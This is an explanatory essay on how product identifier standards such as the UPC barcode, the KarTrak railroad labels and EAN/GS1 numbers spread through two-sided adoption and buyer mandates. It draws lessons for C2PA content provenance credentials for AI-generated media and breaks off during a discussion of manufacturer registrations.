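# How industry identifier standards spread, and what that implies for AI content provenance

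## Why identifier standards are hard to start

An identifier standard is an agreed way to give each thing a unique number or name that every participant can read, such as the barcode number on a packet of chewing gum. Other industries have identifier standards for shipping cartons, medicine packs, websites and telephone calls. An industry coalition now promotes a related standard for digital media, which attaches to a picture or video a signed record of how it was made and whether AI was involved. Developers have also begun to sign AI models.

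All of these efforts face the same economic difficulty. Printing numbers is worthwhile only if somebody reads them, and buying a machine to read them is worthwhile only if enough items carry them. Some industries have overcome this difficulty, while others have stalled despite having sound technology.

### The parts of a standard

The Universal Product Code (UPC) is the retail product number of North America. In *A History of the Bar Code* (2001), Stephen Brown, then an official of the council that ran the UPC, distinguishes the code, which is the number, from the symbol, which is the machine-readable mark that represents it. Everyday speech treats the two as the same thing. A working standard also needs a registry, which assigns numbers so that no two firms use the same one, and equipment that reads the mark and acts on it.

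GS1, the international body that now administers retail product numbers, divides a 12-digit number such as 036000291452 into a company prefix (here 036000), an item reference (29145) and a check digit (2). GS1's global office issues short prefixes to its national member organisations, these issue longer prefixes to companies, and each company numbers its own products. Once a member organisation has issued a company prefix, it may not issue a longer prefix that begins with the same digits, so two firms that keep to their own prefixes never produce the same number. With a five-digit item reference, a firm can number 100,000 products without asking anybody.

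The check digit allows a machine to notice a misreading. The rule, in GS1's *How to calculate a check digit manually*, is to multiply the digits alternately by 3 and 1, add up the results, and subtract the sum from the nearest multiple of ten that is equal or higher. For the eleven digits before the last one:

(0×3) + (3×1) + (6×3) + (0×1) + (0×3) + (0×1) + (2×3) + (9×1) + (1×3) + (4×1) + (5×3) = 58

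Then 60 − 58 = 2, which matches the final digit. If a scanner mistakes the 9 for an 8, the sum falls to 57, the check digit should be 3, and the scanner rejects the reading. Any single wrong digit shifts the sum by an amount that is not a multiple of ten, so the rule catches every such error. It also catches swaps of neighbouring digits unless the two differ by five. For example, 1 and 6 add 9 to the sum in one order and 19 in the other.

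The bars encode these twelve digits. Each digit becomes two bars and two spaces with a total width of seven units, and guard bars at the ends and in the middle bring the whole symbol to 95 units. The same product number can also be stored in a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag, which a machine reads by radio without a line of sight. The number does not contain a price. The shop's computer looks the number up in a file that the shop maintains, so "equipment that reads it" covers scanners, computers, the product file and staff who know how to use them.

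### Two sides that wait for each other

The firms that apply an identifier are the marking side, and those that read it and act on it are the reading side. For the UPC, these are manufacturers and shops, and each side pays its own costs. *Upstream, Downstream* (Basker and Simcoe, 2020) describes those costs in the early years. A manufacturer paid once for its prefix, from a couple of hundred dollars to more than $10,000 depending on its revenue. It also had to make room on its labels and sometimes buy printing equipment precise enough for the bars. A scanning system for a supermarket with several checkout lanes cost about $300,000 in 1982 dollars.

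Neither expense is worthwhile unless the other side also adopts the standard. Economists call this a two-sided network effect, in which each side gains more from adopting as more of the other side adopts. *The Economics of Two-Sided Markets* (Rysman, 2009) uses the standard example of payment cards, which succeed only if shoppers carry them and merchants accept them. Basker and Simcoe found indirect evidence of the same effect in the UPC's registration files. They had almost no data on scanners themselves, but a manufacturer was more likely to register when others that sold through the same kinds of shop had already done so, as one would expect if those shops were installing scanners.

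Critical mass is the level of adoption beyond which others find it worthwhile to adopt without pressure. When two groups must adopt a standard, it is a pair of levels, one for each group. The council behind the UPC guessed that it would take barcodes on 75% of grocery labels and scanners in 8,000 supermarkets. *Critical Mass and Mature Equilibria for Two-Sided Platforms* (ten Kate and Niels, 2024) treats critical mass more formally, as an unstable balance from which the system grows to maturity if adoption on both sides is slightly higher and shrinks to nothing if it is slightly lower.

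Such a balance can exist only if growth on one side leads, through the other side, to even more growth on the first. Suppose a 10% increase in shops that read the marks brings 15% more marked goods, which in turn bring 12% more of those shops. The original 10% has led to a further 12%, and the next round will be larger again. If the extra goods had brought only 7% more shops, each round would be smaller than the last and growth would die out. Ten Kate and Niels call this feedback the roundtrip externality. A strong effect in one direction can make up for a weak effect in the other, but if growth on one side makes the other worse off, no critical mass exists.

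### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose that marking an item costs its maker 3 cents, and that the mark earns the maker 10 cents if every shop can read it and proportionately less if fewer can. The maker then profits once more than 30% of shops can read the mark. Suppose also that a shop recovers the cost of its scanners once more than 50% of goods carry the mark. The sociologist Mark Granovetter called these tipping points thresholds in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A threshold is the share of others who must act before a given person or firm gains by acting.

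Now suppose 20% of goods carry the mark and 10% of shops read it. These first adopters have their own reasons to use it, such as a warehouse that already runs on codes, and will keep using it whatever others do. The remaining manufacturers and shops hold back because too few on the other side have adopted it. Then an outside order, such as one from a large chain's head office to its stores, raises the share of shops that read the mark to 40%.

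| Stage | Shops that read the mark | Goods that carry it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 20% | None: makers need 30% of shops, shops need 50% of goods |
| After the order | 40% | 20% | Makers now gain from marking and begin to do it |
| Makers catch up | 40% | more than 50% | The remaining shops gain from reading and buy scanners |
| End | 100% | 100% | Both sides stay without the order |

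In the second row, the outcome depends on when the order lapses. With only 20% of goods marked, the shops under the order are losing money and would switch their scanners off if they could. The order keeps them scanning while the makers respond. If it lapses when 45% of goods carry the mark, those shops stop scanning, reading falls back to 10%, and the makers who had joined lose their reason to continue. If it lapses at 55%, the shops keep scanning because they now gain from it. Real firms reverse more slowly than this, since a shop that has already paid for a scanner may as well use it, and this gives an incomplete rollout some extra time.

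Persuading makers to mark more of their goods also works if the increase is big enough. Raising the marked share from 20% to 45% achieves nothing, but raising it to 55% brings in every shop.

### Who can supply the push

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four ways firms can reach compatibility: decentralised adoption, negotiation in a standards organisation, following a leader, and using converters between different designs. Negotiation and leadership matter most for identifiers, because a number is much less useful if only some participants can read it.

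A coordinating body writes the standard, allots numbers or certificates and settles disputes. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) describes the advantage of committees as letting the parties talk before anyone makes an irreversible choice. In principle, talk could be enough, because a maker who must redesign a label cares more about how many shops will have scanners when the label reaches the shelf than about how many have them today. If every maker expects 40% of shops to be ready by then, the makers print the identifier, the shops find marked goods, and the expectation proves right. But if everyone expects nobody to adopt, that expectation also proves right. A committee without power over its members cannot stop makers from delaying when they suspect that the shops will delay.

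An anchor adopter is a participant so large that its adoption changes whether adopting is worthwhile for everyone else. In the example, a chain that owns 30% of all shops can raise the share of shops reading the identifier from 10% to 40% with one decision. Large firms are also more likely to want to go first. Tim Harford, in the BBC's *How the barcode changed retailing and manufacturing*, points out that big supermarkets could spread the cost of scanners over many more sales, whereas for a small family shop a scanner was an expensive way to solve problems it hardly had. The example's single thresholds of 30% and 50% leave out such differences between firms. These differences matter because, as Granovetter's work shows, two groups with nearly the same average preferences can have very different outcomes, depending on whether a few members are willing to move early enough to bring in the next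 few.

A buyer mandate is a large buyer's requirement that suppliers use the standard or face a fee or lost business. From 1983, for example, Kmart required its clothing suppliers to put a barcode on every item. Through a mandate, a company that reads the identifiers pushes its suppliers to add them.

### When adoption lasts only as long as the order

If, in the same example, marking still costs the maker 3 cents but brings in only 2 cents even when every shop reads the mark, the maker loses at least a cent on each item it marks, however many shops adopt the system. A buyer can still get the maker to mark its items by charging a 2-cent fee for each unmarked one, because leaving the mark off then costs the maker 4 cents: the fee plus the 2 cents of lost benefit. If the buyer drops the fee, the maker stops marking. ten Kate and Niels, using a classification from Evans and Schmalensee's *Failure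 to Launch* (2010), call such systems unviable, meaning that adoption falls back to zero from any starting point.

A maker in this position also has good reason to mark only the few items that the buyer inspects. This token compliance satisfies the buyer without the maker adopting the standard in general. It makes adoption figures hard to interpret, because while an order is in force, a count of marked goods looks much the same whether the industry is approaching critical mass or merely obeying. Better evidence is whether suppliers mark goods that the order does not cover, and whether they keep marking goods after the buyer stops enforcing it.

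Viability depends on prices, however, so this position can change. If the cost of marking falls from 3 cents to 1, the maker in the example gains as soon as more than half of shops read the mark. Shops that gain a great deal could instead pay makers 2 cents for each marked item and still come out ahead. Makers also have more reason to accept a common mark if they would otherwise have to print several. According to Basker and Simcoe, the UPC's developers expected retailers to get most of the benefit and suppliers to bear a significant share of the cost. Manufacturers took part anyway, partly because they feared that each large grocery chain would otherwise impose its own symbols.

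### Naming a thing and vouching for its history

Content Credentials are signed records of how a media file was made and edited, in a format written and maintained by an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The roles closely match those in groceries, with cameras and AI generators marking files, platforms and viewers' software reading the marks, and C2PA coordinating. A shop without a scanner leaves the barcode on the packet, but platforms that do not support the credentials routinely remove or corrupt them when they process a file, as C2PA (2025) acknowledges in *Content Credentials Explained*. This makes Content Credentials harder to get started than barcodes.

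A more fundamental difference between a UPC and an AI provenance mark is that a UPC only identifies a type of product. Anyone can print 036000291452 on a counterfeit packet, and the check digit will be correct because anyone can calculate it. Shops accept this risk because they know their suppliers and handle the goods themselves.

A credential needs a digital signature to vouch for anything. The signer's software computes a short fingerprint of the data and encrypts it with a private key that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the data has not changed and that the signer's key produced the signature. Reading tools therefore have a new task, which is to decide whose signatures to accept. C2PA uses a trust list, which names the certificate issuers whose signatures a checking tool accepts. C2PA states that a valid credential shows only that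 its statements are intact and come from a signer the list covers, not that they are true, so a signer who describes a doctored picture as unedited produces a record that passes every check.

A credential that vouches for a picture can help viewers judge that picture from the first day, but they have little reason to suspect a picture without one until honest people normally attach credentials to theirs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 pictures are deceptive and that none of those 100 carries a credential. If 10% of the 900 honest pictures carry one, 910 pictures have none, and 11% of those are deceptive, barely more than the 10% among all the pictures. If 90% of the honest pictures carry one, only 190 pictures have none, and more than half of those are deceptive.

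## The grocery industry agrees on a code, 1969 to 1976

### Labels on freight cars, 1967 to 1977

American railroads tried a shared machine-readable mark several years before grocers did. Their freight cars travel over one another's tracks, and a railroad that lost a car often had to send workers to search its yards. In 1967 the Association of American Railroads, which sets the rules for exchanging cars, adopted KarTrak, a system of coloured labels and trackside scanners from the electronics firm Sylvania.

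Each car carried a label on both sides, made of thirteen reflective strips stacked in a column. Each strip had two stripes, coloured white, red, blue or black. Ten strips gave the owner and the car's number, two marked the start and end of the label, and the last worked like the check digit on a grocery barcode. *Optical ACI*, a 1977 paper by Wiseman, Ingrao and Cracker from a federal programme to improve the system, describes how the scanner read the labels. A lamp and rotating mirrors swept a beam up the side of the passing car, fast enough to read a label moving at 80 miles per hour, and light sensors turned the reflected colours into digits.

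The association amended its rules to require a label on every car passing from one railroad to another, but it did not require anyone to read the labels. According to the First Circuit's *Computer Identics Corp. v. Southern Pacific Co* (1985), an appeal ruling in a scanner supplier's lawsuit against a railroad and its business partners, the railroads had labelled nearly 95% of their almost two million cars at some time by the early 1970s. Between 1967 and 1975, however, they bought only about 400 scanners, in a market with room for more than 10,000.

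Even labelling the cars went slowly, and the railroads had missed five deadlines for it by May 1971, according to Railway System Controls' *How GTE Information Systems Aids Railroads* (1971). Some railroads without scanners did not want to pay for labels, and others did not want to pay for scanners until all the cars had labels. GTE, Sylvania's parent company, tried to persuade them by estimating that a scanner would return 48% to 145% for one use in freight yards and 29% for another, though GTE had an interest in the sale.

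The labels were also hard to keep readable. According to the Association of American Railroads' *Automatic Car Identification Label Evaluation and Repair Plan* (1971), inspectors who checked 61,119 car sides in Chicago that summer found labels on 91% of them and usable labels on 86%. Workers had caused nearly half of the defects by applying labels incorrectly, and dirt caused about half of the rest. By 1975 scanners across the country read about 80% of cars, so railroads had to identify the other 20% by other means.

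Brown attributes the poor readings to freight cars that bounced as they passed the scanner. The federal work points instead to dirty and damaged labels and to scanners too insensitive to read them. *Optical Automatic Car Identification (OACI) Field Test Program* (Ingrao, 1976) reports on a three-week trial in Chicago that compared standard scanners with modified ones. According to Wiseman and colleagues, the manufacturers' latest improvements raised the share of cars read to 91.3%, although some railroads objected that the test site was unlike their own tracks. Other railroads reported more than 95% on cars that never left their own lines, because they washed the labels. Those railroads paid for the washing and received all the benefit, whereas on the national network a car's owner had to pay to maintain a label that other railroads' scanners would read.

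A scanner cost $40,000 to $54,000, plus about $5,100 a year in maintenance. With so few sales, manufacturers had little reason to improve a design that still used 1969 electronics. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Overview of Freight Systems R&D* (1977) described ways to raise the reading rate from 80% to 97%, and Wiseman and colleagues expected a redesigned scanner to cost about $27,000. But in late 1977 the railroads voted by about five to one to abandon the labelling rule, in an association ballot that weighted votes by the number of cars each railroad owned.

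Vice's *How the Railroad Industry Invented Then Immediately Discarded the Barcode* says the railroad industry spent $150 million on KarTrak. It also repeats a claim that the scanners were never connected to computers and only produced printouts that staff came to ignore. That may be true of some railroads, but a joint system in Chicago collected readings for 28 users across 100 rail yards, and the standard equipment could send its lists to a railroad's computer.

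### Executives in place of engineers

Supermarkets wanted automatic identification to save labour at the checkout. In the late 1960s they made less than one cent of profit on each dollar of sales, and checkout clerks were among their largest expenses. Inflation added to the work, because staff had to put new stickers on goods already on the shelves each time a price rose. Gerena (2014), in *Reading Between the Lines*, a history published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, describes how equipment makers had begun to work with individual chains on scanners, with RCA approaching Kroger and Sylvania teaming up with Stop & Shop.

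These partnerships gave manufacturers more reason to fear that each chain would require its own symbol. Each chain already had its own numbering system. Barry Franz, who represented Procter & Gamble in the later negotiations, recalled that manufacturers would have had to keep a separate stock of goods for each chain. A box of detergent printed for Kroger's scanners might not have scanned at Stop & Shop.

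The two sides nevertheless failed to agree when they met in September 1969. According to the BBC, the manufacturers wanted an 11-digit code that could hold the numbers they already used, and the food chains wanted seven digits so that checkout equipment could be simpler and cheaper. Gerena gives the lengths as ten and five digits, and adds that the retailers wanted a number clerks could key in quickly. Both accounts describe the same conflict, in which each side preferred the code that would cost it less.

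Clarence Adamy, the head of the National Association of Food Chains, had already asked the consulting firm McKinsey for help in 1968. McKinsey proposed a first phase of five months for $100,000, which Adamy's association could not afford. He and the heads of five other trade associations then set up a committee of ten executives from manufacturers, distributors and retailers. The committee first met in August 1970 and hired McKinsey.

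The earlier talks had relied on technical staff who, in Franz's words, "were not empowered to solve the problem". They could explain why seven digits were cheaper to read than eleven, but they lacked the executives' authority to commit a company to redesigning its labels. The executives considered only whether a common code would pay and left implementation for later. After seven months they settled on ten digits, five for the manufacturer and five for the product. In the number 036000291452, these are 36000 and 29145. The finished symbol adds one digit before them and a check digit after them. The ten-digit format was largely what the manufacturers wanted, since it let them keep their existing item numbers.

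The committee could not force companies to adopt the code, so its members collected promises. In April and May 1971 two McKinsey consultants, Thomas Wilson and Larry Russell, presented the code to dozens of groups of manufacturers and retailers. They also visited the industry's leading executives and asked each for a written commitment. The last confirmations arrived the night before Burt Gookin, the chief executive of Heinz, announced the code at a supermarket convention in Dallas. Gookin could therefore tell companies that others had already agreed, which made them less likely to wait for one another.

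### The number first, then the symbol

The committee agreed on the number before it knew how a machine would read it. In March 1971 it handed the choice of symbol to a subcommittee under Alan Haberman, who ran a Massachusetts supermarket chain. Settling the number first kept the commercial agreement from depending on untested technology. It also let manufacturers register early. The files that Basker and Simcoe studied contain entries from 1972, a year before the subcommittee chose the symbol.

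The subcommittee needed a symbol of no more than 1.5 square inches, since a larger one would take up too much space on the packet. Printers had to be able to reproduce it with ordinary equipment, and scanners had to read it whichever way the packet faced. Firms including RCA, Singer, Pitney Bowes and IBM submitted designs, and each had to agree to give up ownership of its symbol if the industry adopted it. Researchers at the Battelle Institute in Ohio tested prototypes in the laboratory, and RCA installed equipment in a Kroger store near Cincinnati in July 1972.

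The main rivals were RCA's bull's-eye, a set of concentric rings, and IBM's rows of straight bars. Rings look the same from every direction, so a single scanning line through the centre can read them, but printing presses tended to smear their edges. IBM's engineers made straight bars readable at any angle by having the scanner draw two crossed beams, so that at least one would pass through the bars. Their design held more information in the same area and could be read with poorer printing, but it needed more computation.

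IBM addressed that drawback in its final presentation in January 1973. Bob Evans, an IBM executive, showed the subcommittee a silicon disc about the size of a silver dollar. He said each circuit on it had the power of some medium-sized computers of the day, and that IBM would put this power at every checkout. The subcommittee chose a version of IBM's design in March, and the industry announced it in April. The IBM team included Joseph Woodland, who had helped invent the bull's-eye in the 1940s.

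A new body, the Uniform Grocery Product Code Council, issued the manufacturers' five-digit prefixes. Its sliding scale of fees made joining cheap for small food producers, but large companies joined first. Firms with annual sales below $2 million made up 26% of new registrations in 1972 and 86% by 1978. The code's developers expected fewer than 10,000 companies would ever use it.

### Half the goods and thirty stores

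McKinsey calculated for the committee that the system would pay off once 75% of grocery goods carried the code and 8,000 supermarkets, about a quarter of those then operating, could scan it. The target for goods was probably higher because scanning saves a clerk time only on marked items, so a store with few of them gains little, while a national manufacturer needs to redesign each label only once to serve every scanning store in the country.

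The first sale with the new symbol took place on June 26, 1974, when a cashier at a Marsh supermarket in Troy, Ohio, scanned a pack of Wrigley's chewing gum and the register recorded 67 cents. Two other stores, in New Jersey and Michigan, ran trials of IBM equipment the same week, according to the trade paper Supermarket News.

By mid-1975, manufacturers had marked half of supermarket items by volume, two-thirds of the target, but only thirty stores were scanning. A year later the council's newsletter listed 4,412 manufacturer registrations and 78 scanner installations. The registrations were more than 40% of the companies the developers had ever expected to join, but the installations were less than 1% of the 8,000 stores McKinsey thought necessary.

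Both measures of how widely manufacturers adopted the symbol need some care. Basker and Simcoe point out that registering gave a company the right to a prefix but did not oblige it to print anything, so registrations overstate the number of firms that had changed their labels. A measure by volume gives more weight to products that sell in large quantities, such as well-known brands of soap or cereal. A store's best-selling brands could therefore carry the symbol while most of the different products on its shelves still lacked it. This may be why Supermarket News reports that stores had to apply many of the symbols themselves in the early days, and that about five years passed before most products arrived with them.

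### Why marking ran ahead of reading

The simplest reason for the gap was that stores had to pay far more than manufacturers. Even the largest manufacturers paid a one-off fee of just over $10,000, which covered every store in the country. A scanning system cost about $300,000 in 1982 dollars, and a chain had to buy one for each supermarket. At a profit of less than one cent per dollar of sales, a supermarket had to sell more than $30 million of goods to earn that much. Equipping 8,000 stores would have cost about $2.4 billion, while the 4,412 registered manufacturers would have paid a total of about $44 million even at $10,000 each.

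Manufacturers had expenses beyond registration, and some had more trouble with printing. The Miller Brewing Company was still printing its bottle labels on a press from 1908. Others worried that badly printed symbols would make their products look shoddy, and brought samples to IBM's laboratory in Raleigh, North Carolina, to check that they scanned.

Many food companies, though, already had to redesign their labels, because in 1973 the Food and Drug Administration required extra information on foods with added nutrients or nutritional claims. A company that had to make new printing plates anyway could add the symbol at little further cost. The committee could not have planned this coincidence, which probably did a good deal to help marking reach half of volume so quickly. The committee members also helped, since they held senior posts and could overrule reluctant managers in their own companies.

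Retailers were harder to persuade. McKinsey based its case on savings that a store manager could measure quickly, in checkout labour and in marking and changing prices. It played down the value of knowing exactly what had sold, which it could not easily quantify. Gerena puts the expected savings at $1.4 billion for the whole grocery industry, mostly for retailers. Brown reports a much smaller projection, of more than $40 million by the mid-1970s, and says the industry fell short of it.

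Early experience gave store managers reason to doubt these savings. In a 2004 paper that Gerena summarises, the economists Nilotpal Das and James Mulligan found that the first scanners went mainly to stores in higher-income areas. Customers there may have valued a faster checkout, but the stores' costs did not fall at first. Elsewhere, managers whose customers cared more about price than speed saw little point in buying scanners. Before the 1980s, equipment makers did not sell scanners that could reliably read wet, torn or crumpled symbols. Without them, stores would not have made all the savings McKinsey had promised, even if every product had carried a symbol.

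Within the first couple of years, Business Week declared the effort a failure in an article called "The Supermarket Scanner That Failed". Almost no stores were scanning in 1976, but the article was a poor forecast because manufacturers had already done much of the work that could make scanning worthwhile.

### Laws that kept a price on every item

Scanning meant supermarkets could stop putting price stickers on individual items. They could keep the price on the shelf edge and in the store's computer, and change it in moments. Consumer advocates, led by Carol Tucker-Foreman of the Consumer Federation of America, objected that shoppers would find it harder to compare prices. They also feared that stores would charge the wrong price or track what people bought. Unions feared that scanners would eliminate their members' jobs, and pickets kept IBM's engineers from entering a Virginia store to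 introduce the equipment.

The two groups together pressed for item-pricing laws, which required supermarkets with scanners to keep putting prices on individual items. By 1976 California, Michigan, New York, Connecticut, Massachusetts and Rhode Island had passed them. These laws weakened McKinsey's business case by removing one of its two main savings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $300,000 system saves a store $60,000 a year at the checkout and $40,000 a year in price marking. It pays for itself in three years. Under an item-pricing law it would take five, and a chain with thin profits and expensive loans might well decide not to buy it.

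Brown argues that the advocates put at risk a system that later benefited consumers more than anyone else. As an official of the code council, he had an interest in saying so, but Basker later found that grocery prices fell considerably in the first decade of automated checkouts. The worry about wrong prices was still reasonable in 1976, when few shoppers had seen a scanner and none could see the price in the computer until the register displayed it.

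The laws slowed adoption, but they cannot be the main reason so few stores were scanning, because most states had no such law and the whole country still had only 78 installations. In a 1999 report that Gerena quotes, PricewaterhouseCoopers attributed the chains' reluctance to high interest rates and an unstable economy as well as the laws.

In 1976 supermarkets had a smaller share of the scanners they needed than the railroads had by 1975. The railroads had bought about 4% of the scanners they could have used, and had labelled nearly every car. But their labels had to survive outdoors for years, and each one that failed cost its owner money to clean or replace. A grocery symbol had to last only until somebody bought the packet, and each new packet was printed with its own. Once a manufacturer had redesigned its label, it paid almost nothing to keep printing the symbol while it waited for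 stores to install scanners. The number of marked products could therefore keep growing for years before large retailers began ordering their suppliers to use the code.

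## Barcodes spread beyond groceries, 1977 to 1992

American supermarkets had 78 scanner installations in mid-1976 and more than 10,000 by the end of 1984, above the 8,000 stores that McKinsey had thought necessary. Growth was slow until about 1981 and much faster afterwards. *Raising the Barcode Scanner* (Basker, 2012) takes the 1984 figure from a trade association that regularly phoned equipment makers for lists of their installations.

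By 1980 more than 90% of grocery products displayed barcodes, according to a 1984 source that Basker and Simcoe cite, while McKinsey's plan had needed only 75%. From 1979 manufacturers introduced scanners that could read smaller symbols and, with the help of holographic optics, wet or damaged ones. According to Supermarket News, scanners were also smaller and cheaper by 1980, so retailers could see a return on the money. Union opposition had also eased. In March 1976 a joint committee of grocery companies and unions reached an understanding that the unions would not block scanners or pursue item-pricing laws, and that the companies would leave prices on most products.

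Kroger and Safeway, two of the largest chains, were among the most active early buyers of scanners, but by the end of 1984 only about half of Kroger's stores and a third of Safeway's had them. Large chains generally installed scanners gradually, so a large chain did not move the whole market with a single decision, unlike the chain in the earlier worked example. The pace also differed from one chain to another. *Market Structure, Uncertainty, and Intrafirm Diffusion* (Levin, Levin and Meisel, 1992) used monthly data on 63 grocery chains in 32 large cities to study what determined that pace.

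In January 1985, 29% of American supermarkets were scanning barcodes. An executive at the equipment maker NCR later recalled that 70% were scanning by about 1986, but that would have taken more installations in two years than in the previous ten, so his date is probably a few years too early.

### What a scanner was worth to a store

Basker measured the benefit by matching the installation lists to census records of individual stores for 1972, 1977 and 1982. She could identify 3,683 stores with certainty, about 35% of the new installations. She defined labour productivity as a store's revenue per dollar of payroll.

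Stores that bought scanners early were larger and already improving faster than stores that never bought them, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have overstated the effect of scanners. Basker instead compared stores that had scanners by 1982 with stores that installed them in 1983 or 1984, since these groups differed mainly in when they got scanners. She also found no sign that stores were already doing better shortly before installation, which would have suggested some other cause.

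Scanners raised labour productivity by about 4.5% on average. The whole gain came from a smaller payroll, since sales did not change. A store with the average payroll of $816,000 in 1982 dollars saved about $36,500 a year. A scanning system cost about $300,000, so it would have taken more than eight years to pay for itself, and some stores were replacing their systems within a few years. A store that installed a scanner in January gained only 2.2% in the first year, probably because managers and cashiers had to learn the system.

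Basker concludes that low profits held scanners back more than the difficulty of coordinating the two sides, but her results for different kinds of store make those two causes hard to separate. A store that earned half its revenue from packaged groceries, the goods most likely to carry a barcode, gained 1.4% from its scanner, while a store that earned 70% from them gained 5.7%. If that trend continued to a store where every item carried a barcode, the gain would be about 12%, or nearly $100,000 a year, and the system would pay for itself in about three years. This extrapolation goes well beyond the stores she observed, but it suggests that scanners were unprofitable partly because too many goods still had no barcode.

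She also estimates that each additional barcoded product saved a store about $28 a year, but the manufacturer paid to print the symbol.

Marketing researchers use the term co-diffusion for two innovations that spread together because each makes the other more useful. Bucklin and Sengupta studied supermarket scanners and UPC symbols as a case of this in *The Co-Diffusion of Complementary Innovations* (1993). Basker and Simcoe later tested the effect of marking on scanning by comparing food stores that sold different mixes of goods. A store was more likely to install a scanner if it sold more goods from industries where many manufacturers had registered for the UPC. A typical difference between stores on this measure (one standard deviation) raised the yearly chance of installing a scanner by 23%. Among stores that had installed scanners by 1984, it made only a 3% difference to the yearly chance.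 The supply of marked goods helps explain which stores bought scanners, but it explains little about when they bought them.

### The European number and GS1

In 1977 manufacturers and retailers from twelve European countries founded the European Article Numbering Association (EAN) to run their own product numbering system. Its numbers had thirteen digits, one more than the UPC, and the opening digits showed which national organisation had issued the company's prefix.

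The designers fitted the extra digit into a symbol of the same width. Each of the six digits in the left half can take either of two bar patterns, and the sequence of patterns across the six encodes the thirteenth digit. The UPC uses only the first pattern in its left half, and that sequence stands for zero in the European system. A European scanner therefore reads the American number 036000291452 as 0036000291452. The check digit stays the same because a zero at the front adds nothing to the sum.

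Compatibility worked in only one direction. Many American shops' computer files had room for only twelve digits, so a European exporter usually needed a North American number as well. The American council asked retailers to be ready for thirteen digits by January 2005. The two councils signed a cooperation agreement in 1990, the American council joined the European one in 2002, and the combined organisation took the name GS1 in 2005. This union came almost thirty years after the European code appeared, when both codes were already in general use. It removed the remaining duplication but did little to persuade shops to start scanning.

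European shops took up scanning later than American ones. Beck, Grajek and Wey (2005), in *The diffusion of barcode scanning in European retailing*, used the association's yearly counts of scanning shops in ten countries from 1981 to 1996. They fitted each country's figures to an S-shaped curve, on which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off:

S(t) = γN / (1 + exp(−β(t − τ)))

Here S(t) is the number of shops scanning in year t, N is the total number of shops, γ is the share that will eventually scan, β is the speed of growth, and τ is the year in which scanning reaches half its final level.

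Scanners spread at similar speeds and times across the ten countries, reaching the halfway point around the end of 1993 on average. The estimated final levels ranged from 24% of shops in Austria and 15% in Britain to 5% in Germany and 1% in Italy. These estimates look far too low today. Beck and colleagues suggest that the counts covered only the first generation of fixed checkout scanners, and countries also differed in what they counted as a shop. For Ireland, the data probably end before growth had reached its halfway point.

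All ten countries had the same code, so the standard cannot explain these differences. Beck and colleagues found more scanning where retail sales or the economy were growing, and where rising wages made saving labour more worthwhile. They could not determine whether competition helped. *Estimating level effects in diffusion of a new technology*, a 2009 journal article, also reports effects of scale, income and labour costs. *Hypermarket Competition and the Diffusion of Retail Checkout Barcode Scanning*, which covers the same countries and years, concludes that the arrival of very large stores reduced scanning in the long run, and suggests that it widened the divide between types of shop. Small shops competing with these stores may have had little reason to buy scanners.

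### Kmart and Walmart order barcodes on clothing

General-merchandise chains initially used scanners to track stock rather than to save labour at the checkout. In 1981 Kmart gave its staff hand-held wands to scan hardware and similar goods on the shop floor and in the stockroom, so they could restock what had sold. Walmart reported investing in checkout systems that used the UPC in every annual report from 1982 to 1986.

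Clothing stock was harder for these chains to manage than food, because a shirt comes in many combinations of colour, fabric, collar and sleeve, and a shop needs to know which have sold out. The trade calls each combination a stock-keeping unit. Abernathy, Dunlop and colleagues (1995), in *The Information-Integrated Channel*, surveyed 118 business units of American clothing makers, together accounting for about 30% of the industry's domestic shipments. The average business unit offered 3,871 stock-keeping units in 1988 and 6,304 in 1992. A jeans maker might have 10,000 to 20,000.

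Before each combination of size and colour had its own code, retailers ordered clothes months ahead and marked down whatever did not sell. The codes let a chain start with a small order and then restock the exact sizes and colours that customers bought. By 1992, daily or weekly deliveries made up 73% of the surveyed clothing makers' sales to national chains, about two-thirds of their sales to mass merchants such as Walmart, and less than 30% of their sales to department stores.

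This kind of stock control works only if every garment carries the code. Kmart required its clothing suppliers to barcode every item from 1983, and Walmart did the same from 1987. Requiring barcodes on every item also made token compliance harder than requiring them on a few product lines would have.

Both chains relied on the UPC, so clothing suppliers could use the same label for both and did not need a separate symbol for each chain, a problem grocery manufacturers had feared. Walmart had exchanged data among its own stores and warehouses in a private format, but moved to common standards when it began sharing sales data with suppliers such as Procter & Gamble in the late 1980s.

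The survey by Abernathy and colleagues shows how far clothing makers had gone by 1988, five years after Kmart's order, and by 1992:

| Measure | 1988 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume with a barcode for each stock-keeping unit | 22% | 60% |
| Volume ordered electronically, from computer to computer | 4.5% | 31.6% |
| Share of shipments going to mass merchants | 12% | 19% |
| Share of shipments going to national chains | 13% | 15% |

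In 1988, 22% of clothing was barcoded and 25% went to mass merchants and national chains, roughly what one would expect if suppliers marked clothes only for the chains that insisted on it. By 1992, 60% was barcoded but only 34% went to those chains, so suppliers were marking many clothes for other customers. The comparison is rough because the survey weights business units equally when averaging the barcoded share but weights the shipment shares by sales.

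The extra marking may have been voluntary, but department stores such as Dillard's were also starting to make demands of suppliers. In interviews, retail, clothing and textile firms repeatedly told Abernathy and colleagues that suppliers had adopted barcodes and electronic ordering because retailers pressured them. Only a few suppliers, mostly large ones with well-known brands, had done so through a real partnership with retailers. Most faced written rules, and some retailers fined suppliers whose deliveries did not match the order by size and colour.

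### Who registered, and why

Basker and Simcoe studied the spread of the UPC across American manufacturing. They matched names and addresses from the code council's files, which held close to 100,000 registrations through 1992, to confidential Census Bureau records. Their data follow about 779,300 manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1992.

Large firms registered first in every industry. Registered firms already employed about 60% of food manufacturing workers in 1975, and that share barely changed afterwards. In clothing, textiles, furniture and electronics, registration began to grow only in the early 1980s. Across all industries, new registrations climbed steadily from the late 1970s, with an extra cluster in 1983, the year of Kmart's order.

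Basker and Simcoe wanted to know whether manufacturers registered because the shops they supplied were installing scanners. They had no records of scanners outside groceries and no list of which manufacturer supplied which shop, so they used registrations by other suppliers to the same kinds of shop as a proxy for scanning. They reasoned that shops with more barcoded goods are more likely to scan.

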